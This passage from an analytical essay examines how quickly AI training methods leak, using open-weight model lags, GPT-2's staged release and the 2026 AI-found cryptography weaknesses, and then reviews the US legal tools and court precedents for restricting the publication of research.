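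The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two slightly older open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

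Not all the tests show that open models are weakest at hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. But in cybersecurity it matched one from February 2026, so its lag there was two months shorter.

The lag can overstate the effect of secrecy. A company that learned all of its rival's methods on the day of a release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months in Epoch AI's example. There could therefore be a three-month lag even without secrets. Developers of open models also tend to have fewer chips, which slows them down regardless of what they know.

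The measured lag also depends on when companies release their models. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's customers could use the model on October 23, but the company only promised the weights by November 4. Kimi was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure on the day the weights came out, or 52 days behind counting from the day customers could use it. The 64-day lag grew to 93 days by December 3 because no better open model had come out.

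In other ways the lag makes secrets look weaker than they are. Developers can use distillation to bring their model's scores close to a rival's without knowing how the rival was trained. Raschka points out that closed companies may also have better models that they haven't released. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

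Amazon's lag is another reason for caution, because its model was almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's even though Amazon is an American company with huge data centers of its own. Skill, priorities and the timing of releases can evidently matter as much as being near the people who know the secrets.

The lag also depends on when we measure it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* shows that DeepSeek-V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a set of tests. By then OpenAI had moved to reasoning models. An open model may catch up with one generation of methods just as a closed company is introducing the next.

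### Do the leading companies still have important secrets?

Shlegeris thinks leading AI companies have few important methods of their own. He would be indifferent between a job at one of them, with access to its private information, and seeing now what he would otherwise learn in about 2.5 months. The median answer from the company employees he asked was similar. He and Anders argue that if the companies had many such methods, open-weight models built with less computing power and worse data could not be so close behind.

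He was estimating how much the information would help him make AI safer, not how much it would help a rival build it. An exact recipe for cheaper training might be of little use to him but very useful to Moonshot. He also has friends in the industry and hears a lot of gossip, including some apparent leaks, so someone without those contacts would learn more from taking the job.

One commenter on the essay believed that labs had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that ideas moved much more easily between labs than from labs to developers of open models. But the commenter struggled to explain why open models were then so close to the labs' own. Perhaps distillation contributed more than Buck and Anders thought, or perhaps the secrets weren't very valuable.

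Both sides could be right if companies have many small secrets. Suppose a company finds one new trick each month, each trick makes training 10% more efficient, and each stays secret for 8 months. The company then has about eight tricks that its rivals lack, which together make its methods 2.1 times as efficient. If better security makes each secret last 11 months, the company has about eleven such tricks, and its methods are 2.9 times as efficient. A rival that stole just one trick would gain only 10%. Twelve tricks a year would make methods about three times as efficient each year, close to the historical rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, so the numbers are at least plausible. The example overstates the company's advantage, though, because its rivals presumably have tricks of their own.

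This makes security more valuable than it looks when we consider one secret at a time. A company that keeps finding new methods can have a lasting lead even though none of its secrets lasts long. But stricter security may slow discovery. In the example, if security measures cut the rate of discovery by more than about a quarter, the company would end up with fewer than eight unshared methods and would have been better off without the measures.

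The public evidence that single breakthroughs spread quickly is much stronger than the evidence that the companies have little worth stealing. Secrets may be getting harder to infer. Buck and Anders point out that companies increasingly sell finished tools, such as coding assistants and agents that use a web browser, which reveal less about the model underneath. But strong competition pushes companies to release new models quickly, and others can then study them.

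In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed companies might gain a lead through reinforcement learning based on feedback from their own users. A rival could know how to do this and still lack the users. The advantage would then come from the size of the business, so secrecy would matter less.

### Will AI researchers find secrets faster?

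AI systems that do research could shorten the time a method stays secret by helping others rediscover it faster. They may also get better at inferring hidden information from public clues. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 studied published security fixes for the Firefox browser and turned them into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Guesses about a rival's training method may be harder to check, because testing one may require a large and expensive training run, whereas a program can quickly check whether an attack works.

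The simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose AI makes research three times as fast for everyone, so that d rises from 1 to 3, while the 100 human insiders leak as often as before. The average secret then lasts about 3.4 months instead of 8. But the field now makes as much progress in 3.4 months as it used to make in about ten, so the company gets slightly more out of each secret than before.

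If only the leading company speeds up, however, its secrets still last 8 months, and in that time it makes progress that would have taken two years at the old rate. Epoch AI thinks something like this could happen, because companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models to do their research. In April 2026 it judged that these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Open-weight models only a few months behind would help rivals with enough computing power to run them and test their own ideas keep up.

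Buck and Anders expect a company confident of its lead to feel less pressure to release its best models. Rivals would then have no product to examine and might not even know what was possible. OpenAI was in that position with o1 for ten months, while people were still doing nearly all of the research.

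## Will researchers and companies hold back publication voluntarily?

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish their methods. No law required OpenAI to withhold the method behind o1 or stopped DeepSeek from publishing a similar one. Without a legal ban, dangerous methods will stay private only if enough developers choose to withhold them at the same time.

Researchers can withhold a result completely, delay it, publish it without important details, or share it only with selected people. Partnership on AI, an organization that brings companies and researchers together to discuss responsible AI development, describes several kinds of delay. A team can announce a release date in advance, wait until it has prepared protections or until another group is about to publish something similar, or release weaker versions first and watch what people do with them. A team can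 also leave something out, either by explaining its idea but keeping the trained model private, or by releasing the model but not the way to train it. The Partnership expects these steps to make misuse harder and allow time to prepare, but not to stop malicious users permanently.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. AI researchers normally published their work in full, but OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. It released a version with 355 million weights in May and shared bigger ones with partners who were working on countermeasures. It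 released the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, reports that critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and that some suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". Others thought the delay was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show how easily a malicious person could do the same. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models were not dangerous, but later said that they were and that researchers therefore needed access to them to prepare defenses.

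Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, and a team in Seattle waited several months to release the largest version of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. The programmer Connor Leahy reproduced the full GPT-2 by himself and planned to publish it, but decided not to in order to help establish a norm of restraint. The Brown students still published their version later. The company AI21 Labs released a model with 345 million weights, arguing that models of that size were already public. When developers reason this way, the least cautious one can set the standard for the rest.

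OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse by the time it released the larger versions of GPT-2. Perhaps the models were never very dangerous, or the delay discouraged people from misusing them, or nobody noticed the misuse. The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Three years later, Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, letting people use the model online before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). So a developer that wants to release a model gradually also needs good security.

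### Advice that nobody had to follow

After the GPT-2 dispute, the Partnership on AI asked researchers how to publish risky work responsibly. It issued six recommendations for researchers, research managers, conferences and journals, but had no power to enforce them.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, and ICLR, another leading conference, adopted a code of ethics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) praised both in its advice to the Partnership, though it worried that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. NeurIPS made its change before the Partnership issued its recommendations, so we can't credit the recommendations for it. An author who describes a method's risks can also still publish the method in full.

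The Partnership foresaw why researchers might not go further, even if they agree with the recommendations. A company that delays a release to work on safeguards may see a competitor launch a similar system without any. A scientist who keeps a discovery private may lose the credit for it, and a talented graduate may prefer an employer who lets everyone publish. Conferences can also reject a paper because its authors won't share their data.

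### Why companies publish less now

AI companies have become much more secretive since 2019, but mainly to protect their business. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report that left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

Google DeepMind had published some of the field's most useful findings, including how to balance model size with the amount of training text. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former employees told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad.

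The leading companies still publish a great deal in 2026, but much of it concerns what their models can do. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that OpenAI had put out 376 papers of mathematical results by October. A company can publish a proof without explaining how it trained the model that found it. DeepSeek's detailed recipe for R1 shows that some competitors still see an advantage in openness. One advantage the Partnership mentions is that a company can gain market power when others build on the tools it gives away.

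### Which results are dangerous to publish?

Whether companies are keeping the right secrets depends on which results would do more harm than good if made public. Shevlane and Dafoe assess this by comparing how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have found the result anyway or can't use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." The same is true of defenders, but they also need an effective defense to exist, enough people to work on it, and a cheap way to get it to everyone at risk.

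A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, so it makes sense to publish the flaw once the fix is ready. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme, because publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The two researchers tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

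We can apply their questions to a general gain in efficiency, a case they don't work through. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 calculations, and someone publishes a method that makes training three times as efficient. Training now takes about 3.3 × 10^25 calculations, so every developer whose computing power falls between the two figures can now build the model. These developers are in the Goldilocks zone, since they have the chips and engineers to use the method but hadn't found it themselves. An amateur without a data center gains almost nothing directly, and the leading companies may already know the method.

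Defenders also get cheaper models, which they could use to find flaws in their software or detect fraud. But publishing the method doesn't warn them about any particular attack, so they have nothing specific to fix. Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on how people use the models. If AI helps programmers repair software faster than it helps criminals attack it, publication could improve security. Publication probably helps attackers more in areas like pathogen design, where a defense may take years or may not exist.

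Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out wider dangers from the spread of a technology, such as military instability, and Barnett and Scher's concern about the number of developers would strengthen the case for secrecy. The analysis also leaves out the ordinary benefits of publishing, which are the main argument against withholding a general efficiency gain. These benefits are unusually large because such a gain makes nearly every use of AI cheaper.

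### Do companies keep the right secrets?

Companies already have a strong reason to hide efficient training methods, which save them money and give them a lead over competitors. This interest in secrecy happens to match that of a government that wants to slow the spread of AI.

Company and government interests match less well on how long to keep a method secret. DeepMind's six-month embargo makes sense for a business that expects to have something better by then, but a government worried about new developers might want the same method kept private for years. A company can also decide at any time that it would make more money by publishing.

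Companies also have reasons to hide information that policymakers concerned with safety would want to spread, such as evidence of their models' faults or better ways to make models behave well. Buck and Anders's example of character training may be one such case, since outsiders who could make a model's values more reliable would need the details.

Crootof calls the use of safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy "the pretext problem". She suggests that companies tell the public what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the danger is credible. This would help with finished models like GPT-2, but it is harder with a training method, because explaining exactly why the method is so powerful gives rivals a large hint.

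### When many groups know the same thing

Even a well-meaning company can withhold only its own work, and can't stop others who have found the same result from publishing it. Suppose ten groups have discovered the same dangerous method, and each is 90% likely to keep quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With many more groups, each would have to be almost certain to keep quiet for the method to be likely to stay unpublished.

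| Groups that know | Each 80% likely to stay silent | Each 90% likely | Each 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 82% |

If each of the ten groups is 90% likely to stay silent, the chance that all ten do still depends heavily on whether they decide independently. It would be 90% if they all took the same advice and always acted together, and zero if they were competing for credit so that one of them was bound to publish.

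Groups can influence each other to hold back or to publish. Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private partly because OpenAI had set an example of restraint. But if groups promise to wait only until someone else is about to publish, even a false rumor could lead them all to stop holding back at once.

Doubts about whether others will stay silent can also persuade a group to publish. If ten groups are each 90% likely to stay silent, any one of them can calculate that the other nine will all do so only 39% of the time, so its own restraint will probably achieve nothing. If this reasoning lowers each group's likelihood of staying silent to 80%, the chance that the other nine all do so falls to 13%, which makes the argument for restraint look even weaker.

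Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If everyone followed this rule, researchers would no longer publish just because they expect someone else to. But a researcher who follows it alone may lose the credit to someone who doesn't.

### The encryption findings of 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with results that could endanger almost everyone who uses the internet. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Birch reports that the attack cut the work needed to break the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. Nobody relied on HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it, so publishing the weakness helped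 protect users, as it usually does in computer security.

The later findings concerned encryption already in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, but they withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid.

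The government had a part in these decisions. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA) (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He adds that the companies and the government had kept the matter secret for months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work. Companies may be much less willing to cooperate when the request comes from other researchers.

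Silence was easier in this case than it would be for a training method. Few groups seem to have known about the weaknesses, because finding them took unreleased models. If each group independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three groups and 35% for ten. The companies also lose little by keeping quiet, since they don't sell code-breaking. A company with a better training method wants to use it, which means telling the engineers who need it and selling a product that may give rivals clues.

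Defenders can also protect themselves without knowing the secret. The weaknesses don't affect a newer set of encryption standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, so the NSA could urge people to switch to those. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Once everyone has switched, the secret will matter much less. No similar replacement would make it safe to publish an efficient training method, and there is no obvious organization to warn in advance.

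Secrecy also caused problems. Birch had already noticed in October that none of OpenAI's 376 papers covered cryptography, so the company's silence was a clue. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a different finding, about the newer standards, before publishing it. When a group of respected experts announced that it would review such discoveries, people took this as a sign of disaster, according to Knodel (2026) in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. The experts found that the attack was not practical. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that after the government's warning about the other weaknesses, even security specialists struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

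The bigger problem with holding back is that someone else may find the same mathematics. Two companies found it separately within months, and their announcements that the weaknesses exist have given others a reason to look. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would freely carry out research that Americans could not, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of the story's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

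Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies want to keep looking for weaknesses while withholding what they find. That would give defenders earlier warning than a pause on research, but it would also create more secrets to protect.

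## Can a government forbid the publication of AI research?

AI companies could have refused when the NSA asked them to pause their cryptography research. The US government can legally forbid publication in some cases, but it has no general power to stop a private company or a university from publishing a better way to train AI models. Congress could try to create such a power, though courts would probably let officials use it only against exceptional dangers.

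Four existing legal tools come closest.

| Legal tool | Whom it binds | Private AI research it can reach today |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government staff, contractors and others who agree to secrecy | Work done for the government or with its secrets |
| Restricted data | Everyone | Nuclear weapons information, possibly including what a model writes |
| Secrecy orders | People who apply for patents | Inventions described in a patent application |
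| Export controls | Anyone who sends controlled technology to foreigners | Unpublished methods, if the rules cover them |

### Classified work

US officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets them classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. They can therefore classify a training method that a company develops under a military contract, but not one that it develops with its own money for its own products.

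This kind of secrecy depends largely on consent. Government employees and contractors sign agreements to protect what they learn, and courts enforce them strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. The government could bring more AI research under such agreements by offering companies contracts or classified information in return, but a company that values its freedom to publish can decline.

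Classification gives the government much less control over outsiders. In 1971 the New York Times obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government had to ask the courts to stop the newspaper from publishing it, and lost.

Officials can also prosecute leakers under the Espionage Act, but only after the secret is out. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, points out that a trial may expose more secrets. Officials therefore often discipline leakers internally instead.

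### Nuclear secrets

The government has much broader power over nuclear weapons information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, "restricted data" includes information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and the production of special nuclear material. This information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, without any decision by an official.

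The Act applies even to people who have never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis from Princeton University, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work. Someone who communicates restricted data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop them beforehand.

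Officials have also used the Act against private companies, though rarely. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy, once described one such case as the only one, but later had to correct itself. One official remembered another case, involving laser isotope separation. A former official recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also considered some of the laser fusion technology of the company KMS Fusion to be classified.

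Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act could apply to AI models. If a model explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating restricted data, even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can try to filter such answers. If the model's weights are public, nobody can reliably filter its answers, so the weights might be born secret.

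The Act wouldn't cover most of the methods that matter for building advanced AI. A more efficient way to train models may eventually help someone design a weapon, but it isn't information about weapon design. Officials would have to stretch the definition very far to include it.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if it decides that disclosure would harm national security. The patent office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016).

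The government seldom imposes secrecy orders on independent inventors. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), 5,784 orders were in force at the end of the 2017 fiscal year, most of them renewed year after year. Of the 132 new orders that year, 39 were on private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest. The yearly number may have fallen since. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership While Lawsuit Plays Out* (2025) gives a more recent estimate of about 50 orders a year from 600,000 patent applications, or about one in 12,000.

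An order could cover an AI training method, since the Act isn't limited to particular technologies. Outsiders can't tell how likely this is, because the government had not released its current criteria when the Federation of American Scientists reported on the 2018 figures. But the government can impose an order only after an inventor applies for a patent, so the Act does little to contain methods that AI companies keep as trade secrets or that researchers post online without filing an application.

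### Export controls and their exemptions

The Commerce Department's export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. A company may need a license to send a controlled method abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the United States (legally a "deemed export"). The department can use these rules forcefully against a product that a company hasn't made public. In June 2026, for example, it used them to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

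But the rules don't apply to published information or "fundamental research". Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's guide for universities, lists the conditions for research to count as fundamental. The work must be in a field of science, engineering or mathematics where researchers ordinarily publish and share their results widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted any restrictions for business or security reasons. If they meet these conditions, they can generally work even with citizens of countries that the United States considers a threat.

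Suppose an American company finds a way to train models at a third of the usual cost, and the government has put such methods on its control list. The company would need a license to email the method to one engineer in China, but it could generally post the same description on a public website without one. Export controls can therefore help a company or government keep a method secret, but they do little to stop someone who wants to publish it.

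The exemption for fundamental research reflects a Cold War policy. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology by many routes, and that open university research contributed little. Three years later President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). He told agencies to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, agencies were to classify the work, and they were to consider whether classification was needed before awarding a grant.

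The directive covers only federally funded research at universities and laboratories, not companies' proprietary work. It also allows restrictions that Congress has put into law. Shortly after Reagan signed it, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that it contained a loophole. A later president can also replace the directive without asking Congress.

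Both protections still stood in 2026. Mayer Brown called the directive "still-current" in March and described the export exemption as law in force. According to the university association COGR (2025), the Defense Department told its program managers in guidance released in August 2025 to avoid publication reviews and export restrictions on fundamental research unless a law or regulation required them. The department presumes that all the basic research it funds is fundamental, and so is the applied research it funds on university campuses.

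The government has mostly tightened the rules on who may take part in research. In January 2026, the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, barred certain Chinese military companies from its fundamental research grants and promised more vetting of researchers (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). In its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, the White House extends this approach while promising to keep the research environment open. It also plans to reduce unnecessary classification so that more experts can contribute.

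Mayer Brown nevertheless thinks universities can't assume that this openness will last. It points to a 2025 bill that would deny federal money for fundamental research done with a broad range of Chinese institutions. Such a law would make some collaborations harder, but an American professor could still publish the results of any research.

### What courts have allowed

The Commerce Department could narrow its exemptions by changing its own regulations. A researcher who then needed permission to publish could argue that the requirement was a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it is published. American courts dislike prior restraints even more than punishments after publication, because a prior restraint keeps the public from ever judging the speech.

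In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop publication. Lawyers take the case to mean that the government can block a publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The government can't meet this test just by saying that national security is at stake.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded one judge to temporarily ban an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out how the bomb functions. When The Progressive magazine planned to print his article, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) explains that Morland had drawn the design from unclassified material. The government argued that it was dangerous to combine ideas that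 nobody had published together before.

The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ever decided whether the ban had been constitutional, so the government's best precedent is a single trial judge's decision about the most destructive weapon ever built.

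Two cases about encryption are closer to AI because they involved computer code. In the 1990s the government's export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and discuss it at conferences. He sued because he had to get a license first. A trial court agreed that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel also ruled for him, though it did not extend its reasoning to object code, which is written for machines.

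The panel's decision never became binding. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before a final ruling.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that when judges weigh the government's reasons for restricting code, they must also consider what the code can do.

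Courts have since upheld many restrictions on software because of what it does. Mark and Scher's examples include rules against programs that break the copy protection on films, and the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models, which engineers write, read and discuss. It probably doesn't protect model weights, because nobody uses billions of numbers to explain an idea.

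Some developers might object that a model's weights are inseparable from the text it produces, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. If Mark and Scher are right, a government that wanted to stop a dangerous model from spreading could ban the release of its weights more easily than the publication of a paper explaining how to build it.

### A secrecy law for AI research

Mark and Scher consider how Congress could create an AI version of restricted data. Their warnings about the legal weaknesses of research classification are somewhat more credible because they call it a sound policy and Scher works for MIRI.

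Mark and Scher think the government would need a new law. In recent decisions, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. Whether to impose secrecy on a whole field of AI research would surely be such a question. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden relied on for parts of his 2023 order on AI, is meant to help the government obtain supplies it needs. They doubt that judges would let a president use it to suppress research.

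Even with a new law, an agency might be slow to write the rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposal. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take up to another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take as long as eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rules or answer the comments. In the earlier example with 100 insiders, the average secret lasted no longer than that. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from many of these steps. Existing exceptions for military matters and emergencies might also help.

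A bigger difficulty is deciding what the law should cover. Congress could define nuclear secrets fairly well by their subject, because bomb design has few other uses. But useful AI methods look much like ordinary statistics. The scoring formula in DeepSeek's recipe for R1, for example, uses nothing beyond introductory statistics. A definition broad enough to include unexpected breakthroughs would probably also include a great deal of harmless work. A short list of known methods would be easier to defend in court but would miss the next discovery.

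The agency would then have to justify each ban. Suppose it wanted to stop a paper describing a way to make training three times as efficient. Before the paper led to any harm, someone would have to read it, spend months training a model, and then misuse the model or let someone else misuse it. The government would struggle to argue that this harm was direct or immediate. It would have a better case against a paper explaining how to break encryption that banks still used, since a criminal might act on it within days.

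Mark and Scher recognize this problem. In September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power the way the United States had demonstrated the atomic bomb's. They say there is no clear precedent for banning publication over speculative dangers, even existential ones. A serious disaster might change judges' minds, but by then the method might already be widely known.

Some consider a licensing system for AI models easier to defend than a ban on publication. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to forbid Americans from training designated terrorist groups in law and peaceful negotiation, without having to prove that an attack was imminent. A government could make a similar argument about a model that helps people build biological weapons. It could also set clear safety tests, decide applications quickly and let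 developers appeal to a court. These safeguards make licensing more acceptable to judges than a ban, but requiring a license to release a model wouldn't stop its developer from describing how it works.

### How nuclear secrecy performed

Even if courts allowed strict secrecy, it might not last. Nuclear weapons are the best example for supporters of a secrecy law. American physicists began by voluntarily withholding papers on nuclear fission, an extraordinary step for academics (Quist 2002, *Security Classification of Information*). During the war, the Manhattan Project extended government secrecy to many employees of private companies and universities for the first time.

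Mark and Scher cite one of the withheld results, a 1940 American measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement but got it wrong. They turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. If they had read the American result, their program might have gone quite differently.

The design of the atomic bomb did not stay secret for long. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, using a design its spies had obtained from the Manhattan Project. By 1976 an undergraduate could sketch a weapon from public sources. Yet only nine countries are known to have nuclear weapons, and there is no widely known case of a terrorist group obtaining one.

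The difference is mostly due to materials. Phillips had a design but no plutonium, and a country that wants plutonium or enriched uranium needs large, expensive facilities that other countries can often detect. Nuclear secrecy has worked alongside control of these materials, so we can't tell how well it would have worked alone. Advanced chips play a similar role in AI, but many companies and countries already own them and can use a better training method as soon as they learn it. Mark and Scher also expect secrecy to be harder to enforce for AI, because researchers can do some of their work on personal computers and share it from them.

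### How the government lost control of cryptography

Cryptography resembles AI more closely, because researchers need little more than mathematics and ordinary computers. Until the 1970s, the NSA and its foreign counterparts did most of the advanced work in secret. Academics then began making important discoveries, including public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

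In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society, warning that publishing some cryptography papers might break the law on arms exports. The researchers went ahead. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on the private inventors of a device for scrambling voice calls. It lifted both orders within months, after public protests. In the early 1980s the NSA and academics agreed that researchers could voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication.

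The government had more success controlling products. American companies sold foreigners weaker versions of their web browsers in the 1990s, often with encryption keys only 40 bits long. But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. His supporters also legally exported the program's source code as a printed book, which volunteers abroad scanned into a computer. The government relaxed most of its controls in 2000.

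These controls probably delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, but they also did some lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still supported the weak export versions and attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Britain's experience is a better test of secrecy alone. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented essentially the same method and announced it in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, but it had the method to itself for only about four years. Better security could not have extended that lead, because the Americans had not stolen the method.

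### What wartime patent secrecy did to invention

The economist Daniel Gross studied a much larger experiment in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. It stopped examining their applications, and the inventors could not disclose their work or seek patents abroad. The orders were most common in areas important to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

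This let Gross compare later invention in areas of technology that received many orders with later invention in areas that received few. He found that the orders appeared to keep sensitive technology out of public view. But they also led inventors to shift their work away from the affected areas, and secrecy seems to have made the inventions harder to sell and harder for others to build on.

The study is the best evidence that a government can order thousands of private inventors to keep quiet and largely succeed. But the inventors had unusual reasons to cooperate. Their country was at war, the military was often their main customer, and the orders lasted only a few years. Demand for radar and similar technology also rose and fell with the war, so it is hard to fully separate the effects of secrecy from those of the war. Inventions kept from the public may still have reached foreign spies.

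For AI, the loss of later inventions might be partly intentional. A government that wants to slow the whole field may welcome researchers leaving restricted areas, but one that wants to stay ahead of China would see this as a serious drawback because it would slow its own researchers.

### What other countries can do

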